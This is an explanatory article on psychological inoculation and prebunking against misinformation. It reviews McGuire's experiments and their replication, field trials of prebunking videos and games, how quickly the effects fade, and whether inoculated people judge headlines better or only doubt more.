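# Inoculation and prebunking: when advance warnings protect people from manipulation and when they close beliefs to challenge

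## What is inoculation against persuasion, and what is prebunking?

Inoculation is a way of making people harder to persuade by showing them a weak version of an argument against something they believe, together with an answer to it, before they meet the argument at full strength. The American psychologist William McGuire developed the idea around 1960 and named it after vaccination. In recent years psychologists have used it mainly against misinformation, where it is usually called prebunking, meaning debunking in advance. Such a warning can protect someone from a swindle, but it can also teach them to dismiss an argument that should have changed their mind. The difference matters even more when the warning comes from an AI system that talks to millions of people.

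In the first months of COVID-19 vaccination, a newspaper headline reported that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a dose and that health officials were investigating why. The story was not false, but its wording implied that the vaccine had killed the doctor, and nobody had evidence of that at the time. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, cites the headline as an example of misleading news for this reason. It also gives a template for an inoculation: a warning that people may try to manipulate you by saying X, then a statement that X is untrue because of Y. For this headline, the inoculation might read as follows.

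> People may try to put you off the vaccine with stories about someone who died soon after a dose, such as a healthy doctor who died within two weeks. They will say the injection must have killed him, but the timing alone does not show that. Clinics are vaccinating millions of people, and in a group that large some will die of other causes within any two weeks.

The first sentence is the forewarning. The second is the counterargument, and the remaining three are its refutation. Researchers call the counterargument and refutation together refutational preemption. The counterargument stays weak mostly because the refutation follows it. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* compares the refutation to the treatment that weakens a virus before it goes into a vaccine. Anyone who later sees the real headline has already heard the story and what is wrong with it.

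### Beliefs that nobody attacks

McGuire took up the subject after the Korean War. Following the armistice of 1953, 21 American prisoners and one British prisoner refused to go home and moved to communist China. The press widely reported that their captors had used techniques of mental coercion based on Pavlov's science, according to *On ‘modified human agents’*, a history of the neuroscientist John Lilly's work. "Brainwashing" was then a new word in English. McGuire studied what makes a person able to resist persuasion, at a time when most psychologists in the field studied what makes a message succeed.

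McGuire could build on earlier work. In 1953, Lumsdaine and Janis found that people who heard both sides of a question resisted later propaganda better than people who heard only one, according to *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a master's thesis that reviews McGuire's experiments one by one. Their finding did not explain why hearing the second side helped.

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire started from the assumption that people keep their beliefs less by collecting reasons than by avoiding objections. As a result, he argued, they hold these beliefs with great confidence but cannot defend them. He compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who is in perfect health until exposed to a virus. More supporting reasons would not help much, because the believer already finds them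 obvious. A small dose of the opposing arguments might help, provided that it "stimulates—without overcoming" the person's defences, as McGuire put it a little later.

To test this, McGuire looked for what he called cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared in a society that its members have hardly ever heard anyone question them. He found many about health. Vinson lists four that McGuire used at first: that it is a good idea to brush your teeth after every meal, that mental illness is not contagious, that penicillin has been of great benefit almost without exception, and that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early. In McGuire's pretests, at least three quarters of the students marked the top of a 15-point scale for statements like these.

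Such beliefs may be less defenceless than the germ-free analogy suggests. In *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, Foster (1968) gave psychology undergraduates five minutes to write arguments against a set of statements. They produced about as many against truisms as against less widely accepted statements, and Foster concluded that McGuire had underestimated his subjects. That may be right, but McGuire's theory assumes only that people are bad at answering objections, which is a different skill from thinking them up. He had some evidence for that assumption. When he and his co-author Papageorgis asked students to write in defence of a truism without an outline to help them, about half produced one argument or none.

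### The first experiment and its replication

McGuire and Papageorgis published the founding experiment in 1961. Students first worked through "defences" of several truisms. A supportive defence gave reasons for the belief and left out objections. A refutational defence, which later writers call inoculation, raised objections and refuted them. Some students read the defences and others wrote their own. Two days later, the students read an attack that made the same objections in strong form, then rated their belief in each truism on the 15-point scale. Each student received different treatments for different truisms.

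McGuire ran a companion experiment alone with 168 students at the University of Illinois, and its messages show how such defences were written. One truism was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. In a refutational defence of about 600 words, McGuire first granted that this was obviously true. He then said that one occasionally hears misguided attacks on it and gave two objections: yearly visits would swamp medical facilities, and they would interfere with specialisation within the profession. He refuted these in the next two paragraphs. The attack was the same length and opened with the claim that modern research was beginning to find the common view somewhat fallacious. McGuire described the facts in all these messages as "purportedly factual", and he told the students afterwards that he had written everything as propaganda, not necessarily with regard for the evidence.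 Any resistance the refutations produced therefore did not depend on their being true.

Vinson's review reports the mean belief scores from the 1961 experiment. Students who received neither a defence nor an attack averaged 12.62 out of 15. The attack alone lowered the average to 6.64, between "probably false" and "uncertain" on this scale. When a supportive defence came before the attack, the average was 7.39, not significantly higher than with no defence. With a refutational defence it was about 10.3, or "probably true", so inoculation prevented roughly three fifths of the drop that the attack alone caused.

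Before any attack, belief was higher after the supportive defence (about 14.3) than after the refutational one (about 13.9). McGuire called this apparent strength a "paper tiger". Anyone who measured belief only at this stage would have chosen the method that gave less protection against attack.

For six decades nobody repeated this experiment directly, and the original report gave too few statistics for anyone to calculate the size of the effect precisely. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains had to leave out all of McGuire's own studies for that reason. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) ran the replication as a registered report, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis in advance. They tested students at three Dutch universities on two truisms, one old (antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind) and one new (it is of great importance to invest in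 education). Each student read two essays of 700 to 800 words, either both supportive or both refutational, or read nothing, and then rated the truisms. Two to seven days later, everyone read the attacks and rated the truisms again. The analysis covers 679 people.

| Treatment before the attack | 1961: belief after attack | 2023: belief before attack | 2023: belief after attack | 2023: fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
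| None | 6.64 | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
| Supportive defence | 7.39 | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Refutational defence (inoculation) | about 10.3 | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |

The groups ranked as McGuire would have expected. Inoculated students lost 1.40 points, untreated students 2.22 and those given supportive essays 2.40. The effect sizes are given as Cohen's f, for which 0.10 conventionally counts as small and 0.25 as medium. Inoculation's advantage was 0.26 over supportive essays (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.37) and 0.21 over no treatment (0.10 to 0.33). Fransen and colleagues estimate that the advantage over no treatment was about 0.43 in the original experiment, which lies outside the new interval. The effect is therefore real but probably smaller than the original experiment suggested. Inoculation prevented a little over a third of the loss, compared with three fifths in 1961. The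 result against no treatment agrees almost exactly with the 2010 meta-analysis.

Belief fell about one point further after the attack among students who had read supportive reasons than among inoculated students, but that gap is twice as large as the difference in what they believed at the end. The students who had read supportive reasons finished only about half a point lower because they had started about half a point higher. Supportive reasons raise a belief for a while, whereas a list of objections, even with answers, does not.

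The results also differed between the two truisms. On education, the inoculated students lost 1.74 points, clearly less than the 3.04 lost by the untreated students. On antibiotics, they lost 1.06 points against 1.40, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .444). Fransen and colleagues suspect the weaker result was due to the texts, which were McGuire's originals and more than sixty years old. That is plausible, but the replication still depends rather heavily on one of the two truisms.

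And nobody in the final sample was a doubter. Fransen and colleagues did not invite anyone back who had scored below 10 on either truism, that is, anyone who did not think both statements at least probably true. There were 188 such students, far more than they had expected. McGuire's theory concerns people who already hold the belief, so the rule makes sense as a test of the theory. It does mean that the result is silent about anyone with doubts, and about whether the treatment would have hardened or softened them. (Inoculation of people who disagree about a belief is a separate literature, with separate results.)

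The surprising result about the doubters is related to the way truisms lose agreement over time. In a pilot with 56 students, the statements McGuire had used averaged between 6.25 and 11.73, below the 13 he expected of a truism. The decline had started long before. Vinson collected 80 ratings in 1978, found only 20 at the top of the scale, and concluded that tooth-brushing no longer qualified. He also reports an experiment by Pryor and Steinfatt, from the same year, in which supportive and refutational defences protected strongly held beliefs equally well. Pryor's explanation was that people had by then heard arguments on both sides, so they no longer needed a shock to become interested in reasons. McGuire had predicted something similar for openly controversial beliefs. The Dutch data do not support this, since the supportive essays gave no protection even though agreement was far from universal.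 It is still unclear when supportive reasons alone are enough.

### Objections that nobody refuted

So far the refutations had dealt with the same arguments as the attack. In a second experiment, published in the same year, Papageorgis and McGuire tested whether refutations also protect against other arguments. Some students read refutations of one set of objections to a truism and a week later faced an attack built on a different set. According to Vinson, belief without any defence fell from 13.23 to 5.73, but it fell only to 8.70 among these students. This was not significantly worse than the result for students who had read refutations of the objections used in the attack.

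Refuting one argument may weaken another by making people more sceptical of the whole attack. Papageorgis and McGuire asked students to rate the attack's credibility on a set of items with a maximum total of 70. Students without any defence gave it 53.69, those who had seen the same objections refuted gave it 45.20, and those who had seen only other objections refuted gave it 46.52. This last group thought less of arguments that no one had answered for them. That is useful if the arguments are bad, but the method lowered their credibility without anyone examining whether they were. Of the early findings, this one bears most directly on whether inoculation can close a belief to a good objection.

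Protection against new arguments takes time to develop. In the Illinois experiment, McGuire put the defence and the attack in the same two-hour session. Refuting other objections made almost no difference there, with belief at 9.96 after the attack, compared with 9.94 without any defence. When the attack used the objections that had been refuted, belief was 12.16. McGuire guessed that refutation alarms people and prompts them to look for support for their belief, which takes a while because they have never had to do it before. He expected the alarm to fade eventually, so he predicted that protection against new arguments would first rise and then fall.

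A 1962 experiment tested this with attacks that came at once, after two days or after seven. Vinson reports that it went much as McGuire had predicted:

- The little protection that a supportive defence gave was gone within two days.
- Where the attack repeated the refuted objections, belief after two days was 11.08, only 0.26 below its level in an immediate attack. By the seventh day it had dropped significantly.
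- Where the attack used new objections, people resisted it better after two days than straight away.

These intervals are short and nobody much cared about the beliefs tested, so the results are weak evidence about effects over months or years. Later research has mostly supported Papageorgis and McGuire on the use of same versus different objections. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* reports that the 2010 meta-analysis found it equally effective to refute the arguments people later face or different ones. However, *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents* (2025) says the findings are mixed and cites studies in which refuting the same arguments worked better.

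### Motivation and practice

McGuire thought that people who hold a truism have no motive to defend it, since they see no danger, and no practice in defending it, since they have never had to. A forewarning gives them a motive. Seeing objections also gives them a motive, which is why a refutational defence can work without an explicit warning. Researchers call this effect "threat", meaning the recognition that a belief is open to attack. The refutation then gives people material for defending the belief and a first exercise in using it.

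The evidence for the motivational half is fairly good. In another experiment from 1962, McGuire and Papageorgis told some students that an attack was coming. Final belief was 11.67 with the warning and 10.93 without it, and the gain came from the students who had read supportive defences. This fits the motivational explanation, because a refutational defence is already alarming and a warning adds little to it, whereas a list of comfortable reasons becomes useful only once the reader sees a need for them. The Illinois experiment is also consistent with this. When McGuire gave students supportive reasons as well as a refutation, belief after an attack with new objections was 11.25 instead of 9.96.

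The 2010 meta-analysis, however, did not find that greater threat went with greater resistance. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (2026) has since proposed that threat may work like a threshold. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes the sense of threat as necessary for inoculation but not sufficient. On that view, a warning that someone is out to mislead you is incomplete as an inoculation without an argument and an answer to it.

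The role of practice is less clear. In the 1961 experiment, students who wrote their own defences did worse than students who merely read one, which suggests that rehearsal was not the main source of protection. After the attack, those who read refutations averaged between 11.1 and 11.5, and those who had to write them averaged between 9.2 and 9.5. McGuire and Papageorgis had expected this. They reasoned that unpractised people write poor defences and so end up with less material. In a later experiment, the students who wrote their own defences held out better when the attack raised objections that the defence had not covered, since ready-made answers were then of little use.

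Papageorgis and McGuire ran the most direct test, which was whether inoculated people produce more and better arguments. The inoculated students wrote slightly more replies to the attack, but the difference was well short of significance (p < .20). Judges rated their replies slightly better, at 3.19 against 3.01 on a five-point scale. The judges were high-school teachers untrained in the task, and Vinson gives their ratings little weight. The early experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence that inoculated people found the attack less credible than that they became better at arguing. Both could easily happen together, but inoculation would be a kind of education only if it made people better at arguing.

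### From inoculation to prebunking

The classic method has drawbacks when used against misinformation. Somebody has to foresee each claim and write a refutation for it. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* adds that the method presupposes that people's initial beliefs are accurate, which is a lot to assume about controversial topics, and that it gives people ready-made rebuttals. Roozenbeek and van der Linden, two of the psychologists behind modern prebunking, therefore proposed a "broad-spectrum" version that would cover many messages at once.

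They inoculated people against manipulators' methods instead of their claims. Van der Linden and colleagues call an inoculation issue-based if it deals with one particular claim or story, and technique-based if it deals with a device that turns up in many of them, such as emotional manipulation, a logical fallacy or conspiratorial reasoning. The prebunk about the doctor is issue-based. A technique-based version might leave out vaccines and use a harmless example to show how a headline can make one event look like the cause of another just by putting them side by side. Someone who learns this lesson could apply it to stories about vaccines, crime or the economy.

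A second distinction, between passive and active inoculation, goes back to McGuire's experiments, in which some students read counterarguments and others wrote their own. Passive inoculation gives people the counterargument, nowadays in a text or a short video. Active inoculation has them come up with it themselves, today usually in a game or a quiz. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) lists texts, games and videos among the formats that researchers have tested successfully, though how well they work outside the laboratory is a separate question.

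*Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (2026) observes that some writers also use "prebunking" for labels and simple warnings that do not meet the core criteria of inoculation. This loose usage is a problem because readers can check a prebunk that sets out a claim and explains what is wrong with it, but they have to take somebody's word for a label that only calls a source unreliable.

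Fransen and colleagues doubt that even a full technique-based prebunk is inoculation. They argue that McGuire's treatment always concerns the topic of the later attack and works by getting people to think about why they hold the belief under attack. People who have learned to spot a technique instead resist because they recognise the message as manipulative. McGuire also counted a treatment as a success if the belief did not change, whereas trials of technique-based prebunks tend to ask people how reliable a message seems. Fransen and colleagues point out that someone can recognise that a message is misleading and still end up believing some of it.

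## Does prebunking work outside the laboratory, and how long does it last?

Recognising manipulation does not guarantee resisting it, so it matters what a prebunking trial measures. Researchers most often show people a post and ask whether it uses a manipulation technique, and which one. Some also test whether people judge content better, for example by trusting manipulative posts less without losing trust in neutral ones. Very few have looked at what people do in a real feed, where nobody asks them anything.

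Even within a single experiment, prebunking tends to improve people's recognition of manipulation more than their judgments of what to trust or their choices about what to share. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five 90-second videos, each about one technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. In five online experiments, 5,416 Americans watched one of these videos or a neutral one and then rated ten invented social media posts. Compared with the neutral video, the videos improved recognition of the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's d, for which 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium). The improvement was only 0.10 to 0.32 for telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones, and 0.10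 to 0.22 for choices about what to share. Two of the five effects on sharing could easily be due to chance, and the experiments measured only what people said they would share.

Spotting manipulation is not the same as judging well, either. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, tested six more videos on about 3,200 people. All six led viewers to rate manipulative posts as more manipulative, but only two made them better at telling such posts from neutral ones. (Whether the others simply made people more suspicious is a separate question.)

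### Adverts on YouTube and Instagram

In a field test also reported in the 2022 paper, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of the videos as adverts on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30% of the viewers a single headline, such as one claiming that we must either improve education or deal with street crime. It asked them which technique, if any, the headline contained, and gave four possible answers. A control group with similar demographics answered the same questions without having seen a video.

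The 22,632 answers showed a real but very small benefit. The effect on Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two percentages, was 0.09, or at most four or five percentage points. This was just below 0.10, which the researchers had set before the study as the smallest effect that would interest them. The effect was larger for the video on false dichotomies (h = 0.13) and smaller for the one on emotional language (h = 0.05), although the emotional language video had reached d = 0.49 for recognition in the laboratory.

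Van der Linden was more optimistic, saying in the University of Cambridge press release *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation* that the principle "can readily be scaled across hundreds of millions of users worldwide". Google has since shown prebunking videos to about that many people.

A newer field study, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), reports a much larger effect from an Instagram campaign that targeted 375,597 users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. The campaign's 19-second advert warned about emotional manipulation, using the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. One to ten days later, users saw a poll with another headline and two possible answers. Of those who had seen the advert, 59.6% answered correctly,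 compared with 38.2% of the control group (h = 0.43, with 403 answers from each group). In a second poll five months later, the gap was still about 22 points.

There are good reasons not to take this gap at face value:

- The researchers polled only those viewers who had watched at least half of the advert. To get 403 answers, they had to target 188,137 people in the control group but only 45,285 in the treatment group. The viewers were thus about four times as willing to answer, which suggests that they were more interested in the subject to begin with.
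- With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. The control group did worse than that, and the viewers were only about ten points above it.
- The poll contained no honest headline, so nobody knows whether viewers would have suspected one just as readily.

Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection, the low response rate and the lack of full randomisation, and they describe recognition as only a first step towards resistance. They suggest that the effect lasted because a short message about one technique is easy to remember. That may be right, but any part of the gap that came from differences between the people in the two groups would also have lasted. The same problem affects their one measure of behaviour. Viewers were about three times as likely as the control group to click a link to learn more about prebunking (0.31% against 0.11%), but they may already have been more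 interested.

### Feeds in which nobody asks

Both campaigns asked people a question and so told them what to look for. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) instead told participants to browse a mock social media platform as they usually would. Partway through, a video interrupted the feed, either the emotional-language video from 2022 or one on an unrelated topic, such as bananas or curling. The researchers then recorded how long people looked at each post and whether they liked or shared it. They ran four randomised experiments of this kind, with 3,832 people in total.

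Two of the experiments used a feed of real tweets, and the video did not reliably change how people treated the emotional ones. A third used a feed of invented posts that used five different manipulation techniques, and again the video did not reduce sharing of the emotionally manipulative posts. The video reduced sharing of such posts only in the last experiment, where every manipulative post in the feed was of the kind it had described. The effect was d = 0.16, close to the 0.21 that Roozenbeek and colleagues had found for the same video.

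Wang and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to apply the lesson unprompted. The experiments with real tweets are weak evidence for this, because a computer model selected the tweets for strongly positive or negative language, which need not be manipulative. Someone who understood the video perfectly would have no reason to stop sharing a friend's good news. The third experiment is stronger evidence, because its posts were clear examples of manipulation and participants had just seen the video. A few distractions seem to have been enough to cancel the effect, and real feeds contain many more.

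There is less evidence from live platforms. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) took a list of 967,640 Twitter accounts, most of them followers of people who had posted misinformation, and tried to show half of them a 30-second version of the video. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. In the first of their two campaigns, about 0.47% of the tweets with links led to unreliable sites in both groups. But Twitter's advertising system replaced most of the accounts on the list with similar ones, and many of the remaining users never saw the video. The researchers estimated that only about 7.5% of the people in their data could have seen it, and they could not tell which ones. An effect on so few people would have been almost impossible to detect, so we can conclude little from the study about whether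 the video works.

The paper is more useful for its account of why any such effect is likely to be small. A video can prevent someone from sharing a misleading post only if they would otherwise have shared it by mistake, and many people who share misinformation do it out of political loyalty or habit. The person must also watch the video, take in the lesson and come across the post before the lesson fades. Few people meet all of these conditions. A prebunk might still help the much larger number of people who read misleading posts and never share anything, but data on sharing cannot show whether it does.

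### Election videos in twelve countries

The largest prebunking campaign so far came before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Moonshot, an organisation that works against online harms, launched it that May with Google and Google's research unit Jigsaw, according to Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*. The videos reached more than 120 million YouTube users and dealt with scapegoating, taking information out of context, and discrediting opponents through personal attacks.

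Three months after the elections, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, tested the videos in controlled surveys of 19,735 people aged 45 and over. Participants watched one of the videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. They then rated a mixture of manipulative and harmless posts and headlines. These are the effects (Cohen's d) of the 50-second versions:

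| Video | Naming the technique | Judging how manipulative content is | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Missing context | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Discrediting | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

If we picked at random one person who saw a prebunking video and one who saw the football, the first would score higher about 52 times in 100 with d = 0.08 and about 61 times in 100 with d = 0.38, compared with 50 if the video had no effect. The effect on judgement is also slight on the rating scale. The control group rated scapegoating posts 4.49 out of 7 for manipulativeness and harmless posts 3.86, a gap of 0.63, which an effect of 0.08 widens by roughly 0.15 of a point. So most viewers judged the posts much as they would have anyway, although noticeably more of them could name the technique.

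The improvement in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because it came mainly from viewers becoming more willing to share harmless posts. Only the video on missing context made them less willing to share manipulative posts, and only by 0.04. The scapegoating video made them slightly more willing to share manipulative posts. Twenty-second versions of the videos, about as long as the Instagram advert, helped people name all three techniques but improved their judgement of manipulativeness for only one, discrediting.

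The results varied a good deal between countries. The video on missing context made people in Spain better at telling when content used the technique (d = 0.28) but made Flemish-speaking Belgians worse at it (−0.16). Judgements of manipulativeness improved in only five of the twelve countries. Some national samples had only about 550 people, too few to detect effects this small, so finding no effect in one country is weak evidence that there was none. The Flemish result is harder to dismiss because that sample had nearly 1,500 people.

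During the campaign, Google's polls on YouTube found an average improvement of 1.53%. If that means one or two more correct answers per hundred viewers, the campaign may have taught close to two million people to recognise a manipulation technique when asked. That would be a good return on a cheap advert, but it would not show that many people read the news differently before they voted.

### A vaccine game and a control group

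The same caution applies to games, which take more effort than an advert. *Cranky Uncle – Vaccine* is a phone and browser game in which players learn the tricks of a cartoon uncle who spreads vaccine myths. Vasiliadis, Cook and colleagues adapted it with Arabic-speaking Australians and tested it on 198 people, who took part online in their own time (*Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians*, 2026). Half played the game, and the other half watched a 12-minute video about climate change that did not mention vaccines.

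The main measure was a 100-point scale of trust in vaccines. Participants averaged 61.8 before the activity. Afterwards, the players averaged 67.9 and the video group 67.7, after Vasiliadis and colleagues adjusted for each group's starting score. The 0.2-point difference had a 95% confidence interval from −3.3 to 3.8. Three weeks later, the players were 2.8 points behind the video group, which could also be chance. Trust rose by about six points in both groups, perhaps because people were answering the same questions again. Without a control group, researchers would have credited the game with the whole rise. Earlier evaluations of the game in Uganda, Kenya, Ghana and Rwanda had reported improvements, but they only compared players before and after playing.

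By contrast, Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) reported positive results for a similar game, *Bad Vaxx*, in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*. In three online experiments with 2,326 Americans, players were better, straight after the game, at telling manipulative posts about vaccines from other posts. The effect was d = 0.31 when they played against the manipulators and 0.16 when they played as a manipulator.

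The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Australian trial also measured how well people told vaccine facts from fallacies, and players scored 0.5 points higher on an 18-point scale. That difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, within the range that Appel and colleagues found, but the trial was too small to distinguish it from chance. The trial was large enough to rule out the ten-point gain in vaccine trust that its designers had planned for. Such games may teach people a little about bad arguments without changing how they feel about vaccines.

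The Australian trial also showed how hard it can be to get people to finish a game in their own time. Of the 100 people assigned to play, 26 dropped out before or during the game, compared with 3 of the 98 assigned to the video. Only about half of all participants answered the final survey, so the three-week results are especially uncertain.

### How fast the effect fades

The best evidence on duration comes from *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, in which Maertens and colleagues report five experiments with 11,759 people. They tested a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the game *Bad News*, in which players spread invented misinformation, and a short video about emotional language. Some participants also received a booster after eight or nine days. The table shows the effects as Cohen's d, relative to people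 who were not inoculated.

| Format | Same day | 8–9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | no figure | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost almost half its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks. Memories also fade quickly at first and then more slowly. Maertens and colleagues found no sign of the early rise that McGuire had predicted for protection against new arguments.

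The video began with a smaller effect but kept 78% of it for a month. But Maertens and colleagues also say that, without a booster, the effects of the game and the videos were no longer statistically significant within two weeks. In their paper on Twitter, Roozenbeek and colleagues cite a study in which the effect of the emotional-language video decayed within 48 hours. Including the Instagram result, estimates of how long the effect of much the same lesson lasts range from two days to five months.

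Testing may explain part of this spread. Maertens and colleagues found that testing people right after an inoculation helps preserve its effect, so some experiments may have given participants a booster just by measuring them. People who see a prebunking advert in a social media feed usually aren't tested afterwards.

To find out why the effects fade, Maertens and colleagues tested what people remembered of the inoculation and asked how motivated they were to resist misinformation. People who remembered more also resisted more, and memory predicted resistance better than motivation did. A booster that repeated only the warning improved neither memory nor motivation, and the effect after 29 days was 0.26, hardly more than the 0.23 without any booster. A booster that explained the technique again, without the warning, raised it to 0.44. At least in a booster, explaining the technique seems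 to matter more than repeating the warning.

It is less clear that better memory causes the resistance, because boosters reliably improve people's memory of what they learned but only sometimes make them harder to mislead. Showing the whole video again improved memory at least as much as the explanation-only booster did, yet its effect on resistance was only 0.25. A second round of the game also improved memory but had no significant effect on resistance after a month, though that experiment was fairly small. For the text, the boosted group did better than the single-dose group, but the difference could be due to chance.

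### What fading means for protection and for closed minds

Because the effect fades, a single advert before an election or a vaccination campaign is not enough to protect the public. Repeating it need not cost much, since the Instagram advert cost $8.25 per thousand showings. Maertens and colleagues suggest that forgetting may level off after enough boosters, as it does with other things people learn. Their experiments used at most one booster, so nobody knows how many it would take. They also stress that psychological inoculation protects less well than a medical vaccine and wears off sooner.

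The same decay makes a single bad warning unlikely to close someone's mind for good. Suppose a person is told once that a good argument is a trick. If the warning fades as the climate text did, it will lose more than half its effect within a month, and the person will then judge the argument more fairly. This is an inference, because the trials tested resistance to misinformation, not to good arguments. It also assumes that the person does not act on the warning in the meantime, for instance by no longer listening to the people who make the argument.

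This is much less reassuring when warnings are repeated. In these experiments, people received only one or two warnings, from strangers. Members of a community who keep warning one another give each other boosters, and an adviser that people consult every day could do the same. If repetition does make forgetting level off, as public health campaigners would hope, it will do so for mistaken warnings as well as accurate ones.

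## Do inoculated people judge better, or do they only doubt more?

A prebunk can lower people's trust in false headlines by teaching them to tell false from true, or by making them suspicious of all headlines. A trial that measures only ratings of false headlines cannot distinguish the two. Some of the best-known early trials had this problem. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) points out that one paper on the game *Bad News* collected ratings of true headlines but left them out of its main analysis, and that another did not report them at all.

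Whether a warning improves people's judgment or only makes them doubt more also matters outside the news. If it only makes them doubt more, they will resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

### How to separate judgement from doubt

Judging better and doubting more are separate quantities in signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. A radar operator had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static, and could become more or less cautious about reporting blips without getting better at telling planes from static. An operator who reported nearly every blip caught most of the planes but raised many false alarms, while a more cautious one raised fewer false alarms but missed more planes.

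A reader of headlines faces a similar problem, because true headlines seem more plausible on average, but some false ones seem more plausible than some true ones. The reader accepts every headline whose plausibility seems to pass a certain threshold. Discernment depends on how much more plausible true headlines seem than false ones, and response bias depends on how high the threshold is.

Suppose that someone reads 100 true and 100 false headlines and accepts 70 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. Let H be the share of true headlines the person accepts (0.70) and F the share of false ones (0.40). The usual measure of discernment is

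d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the usual measure of response bias is the criterion,

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.70 becomes 0.524 and 0.40 becomes −0.253. Here d′ is 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78, and c is about −0.14. Someone who could not tell true from false at all would have a d′ of 0. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting headlines, and a positive c towards rejecting them.

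Now suppose the person accepts only 25 of the false headlines after some training. Whether the training has improved their judgement depends on how many of the true headlines they now accept.

| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | Correct judgements out of 200 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 40 | 130 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After training, better judgement | 70 | 25 | 145 | 1.20 | 0.08 |
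| After training, mostly more doubt | 55 | 25 | 130 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

If a trial counted only false headlines, both cases would look equally successful. But in the last row the person also rejects 15 more true headlines, and so makes as many mistakes in total as before. The criterion (c) rises a little even when judgement improves, because the person rejects more headlines overall. A higher c is therefore a failure only when d′ hardly moves.

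Outside the laboratory, the training would leave the doubtful reader worse off, because most of the news people see is true. If 950 of every 1,000 stories in a feed were true, this reader would reject about 143 more true stories and only seven or eight more false ones. Most people already err on the side of doubt. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, summarise 67 papers with 194,438 participants. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons, so they are fairly good at telling the two apart. But in 203 of the comparisons, they made more errors about true news than about false news.

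Reporting results for both true and false headlines does not fully solve the problem. Many trials compare how far the average rating falls for each kind, and count a larger fall for false headlines as better discernment. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham show that this can be a mistake. A person who accepts 90 of 100 true headlines and 60 of 100 false ones might raise their threshold for accepting any headline, and then accept 78 and 40. False headlines have lost 20 acceptances and true ones only 12, which looks like better discernment, but d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart, is 1.03 both before and after. Acceptance of true headlines fell less because so many of them were well above the threshold to begin with.

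### The reanalysis of the games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed data from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19 that takes about five minutes. Participants had rated headlines or posts on a seven-point scale before and after playing. The reanalysis treated each point of the scale as a possible threshold, rather than choosing one, and combined the results into a single measure of discernment, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a better rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1.

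In one small experiment, the 58 people who played *Bad News* got no better at telling which headlines were true. Their average AUC, which measures this ability, was .88 both before and after the game. But they went from being inclined to believe headlines to being inclined to disbelieve them, as their response bias moved from −.16 to .14 on a scale from −1 (accepting everything) to 1 (rejecting everything).

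The next table gives the pooled results for all five papers. The effects are in Cohen's d, which is a different measure from d′.

| | Change in discernment | Change towards doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Played a prebunking game | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Played *Tetris* or nothing | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Difference | 0.08 (p = .606) | 0.41 (p = .012) |

The evidence that inoculation adds doubt is fairly strong, but the evidence that it doesn't improve discernment is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Judging by the figures in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in discernment runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which includes both no effect and an improvement as large as many reported in prebunking trials.

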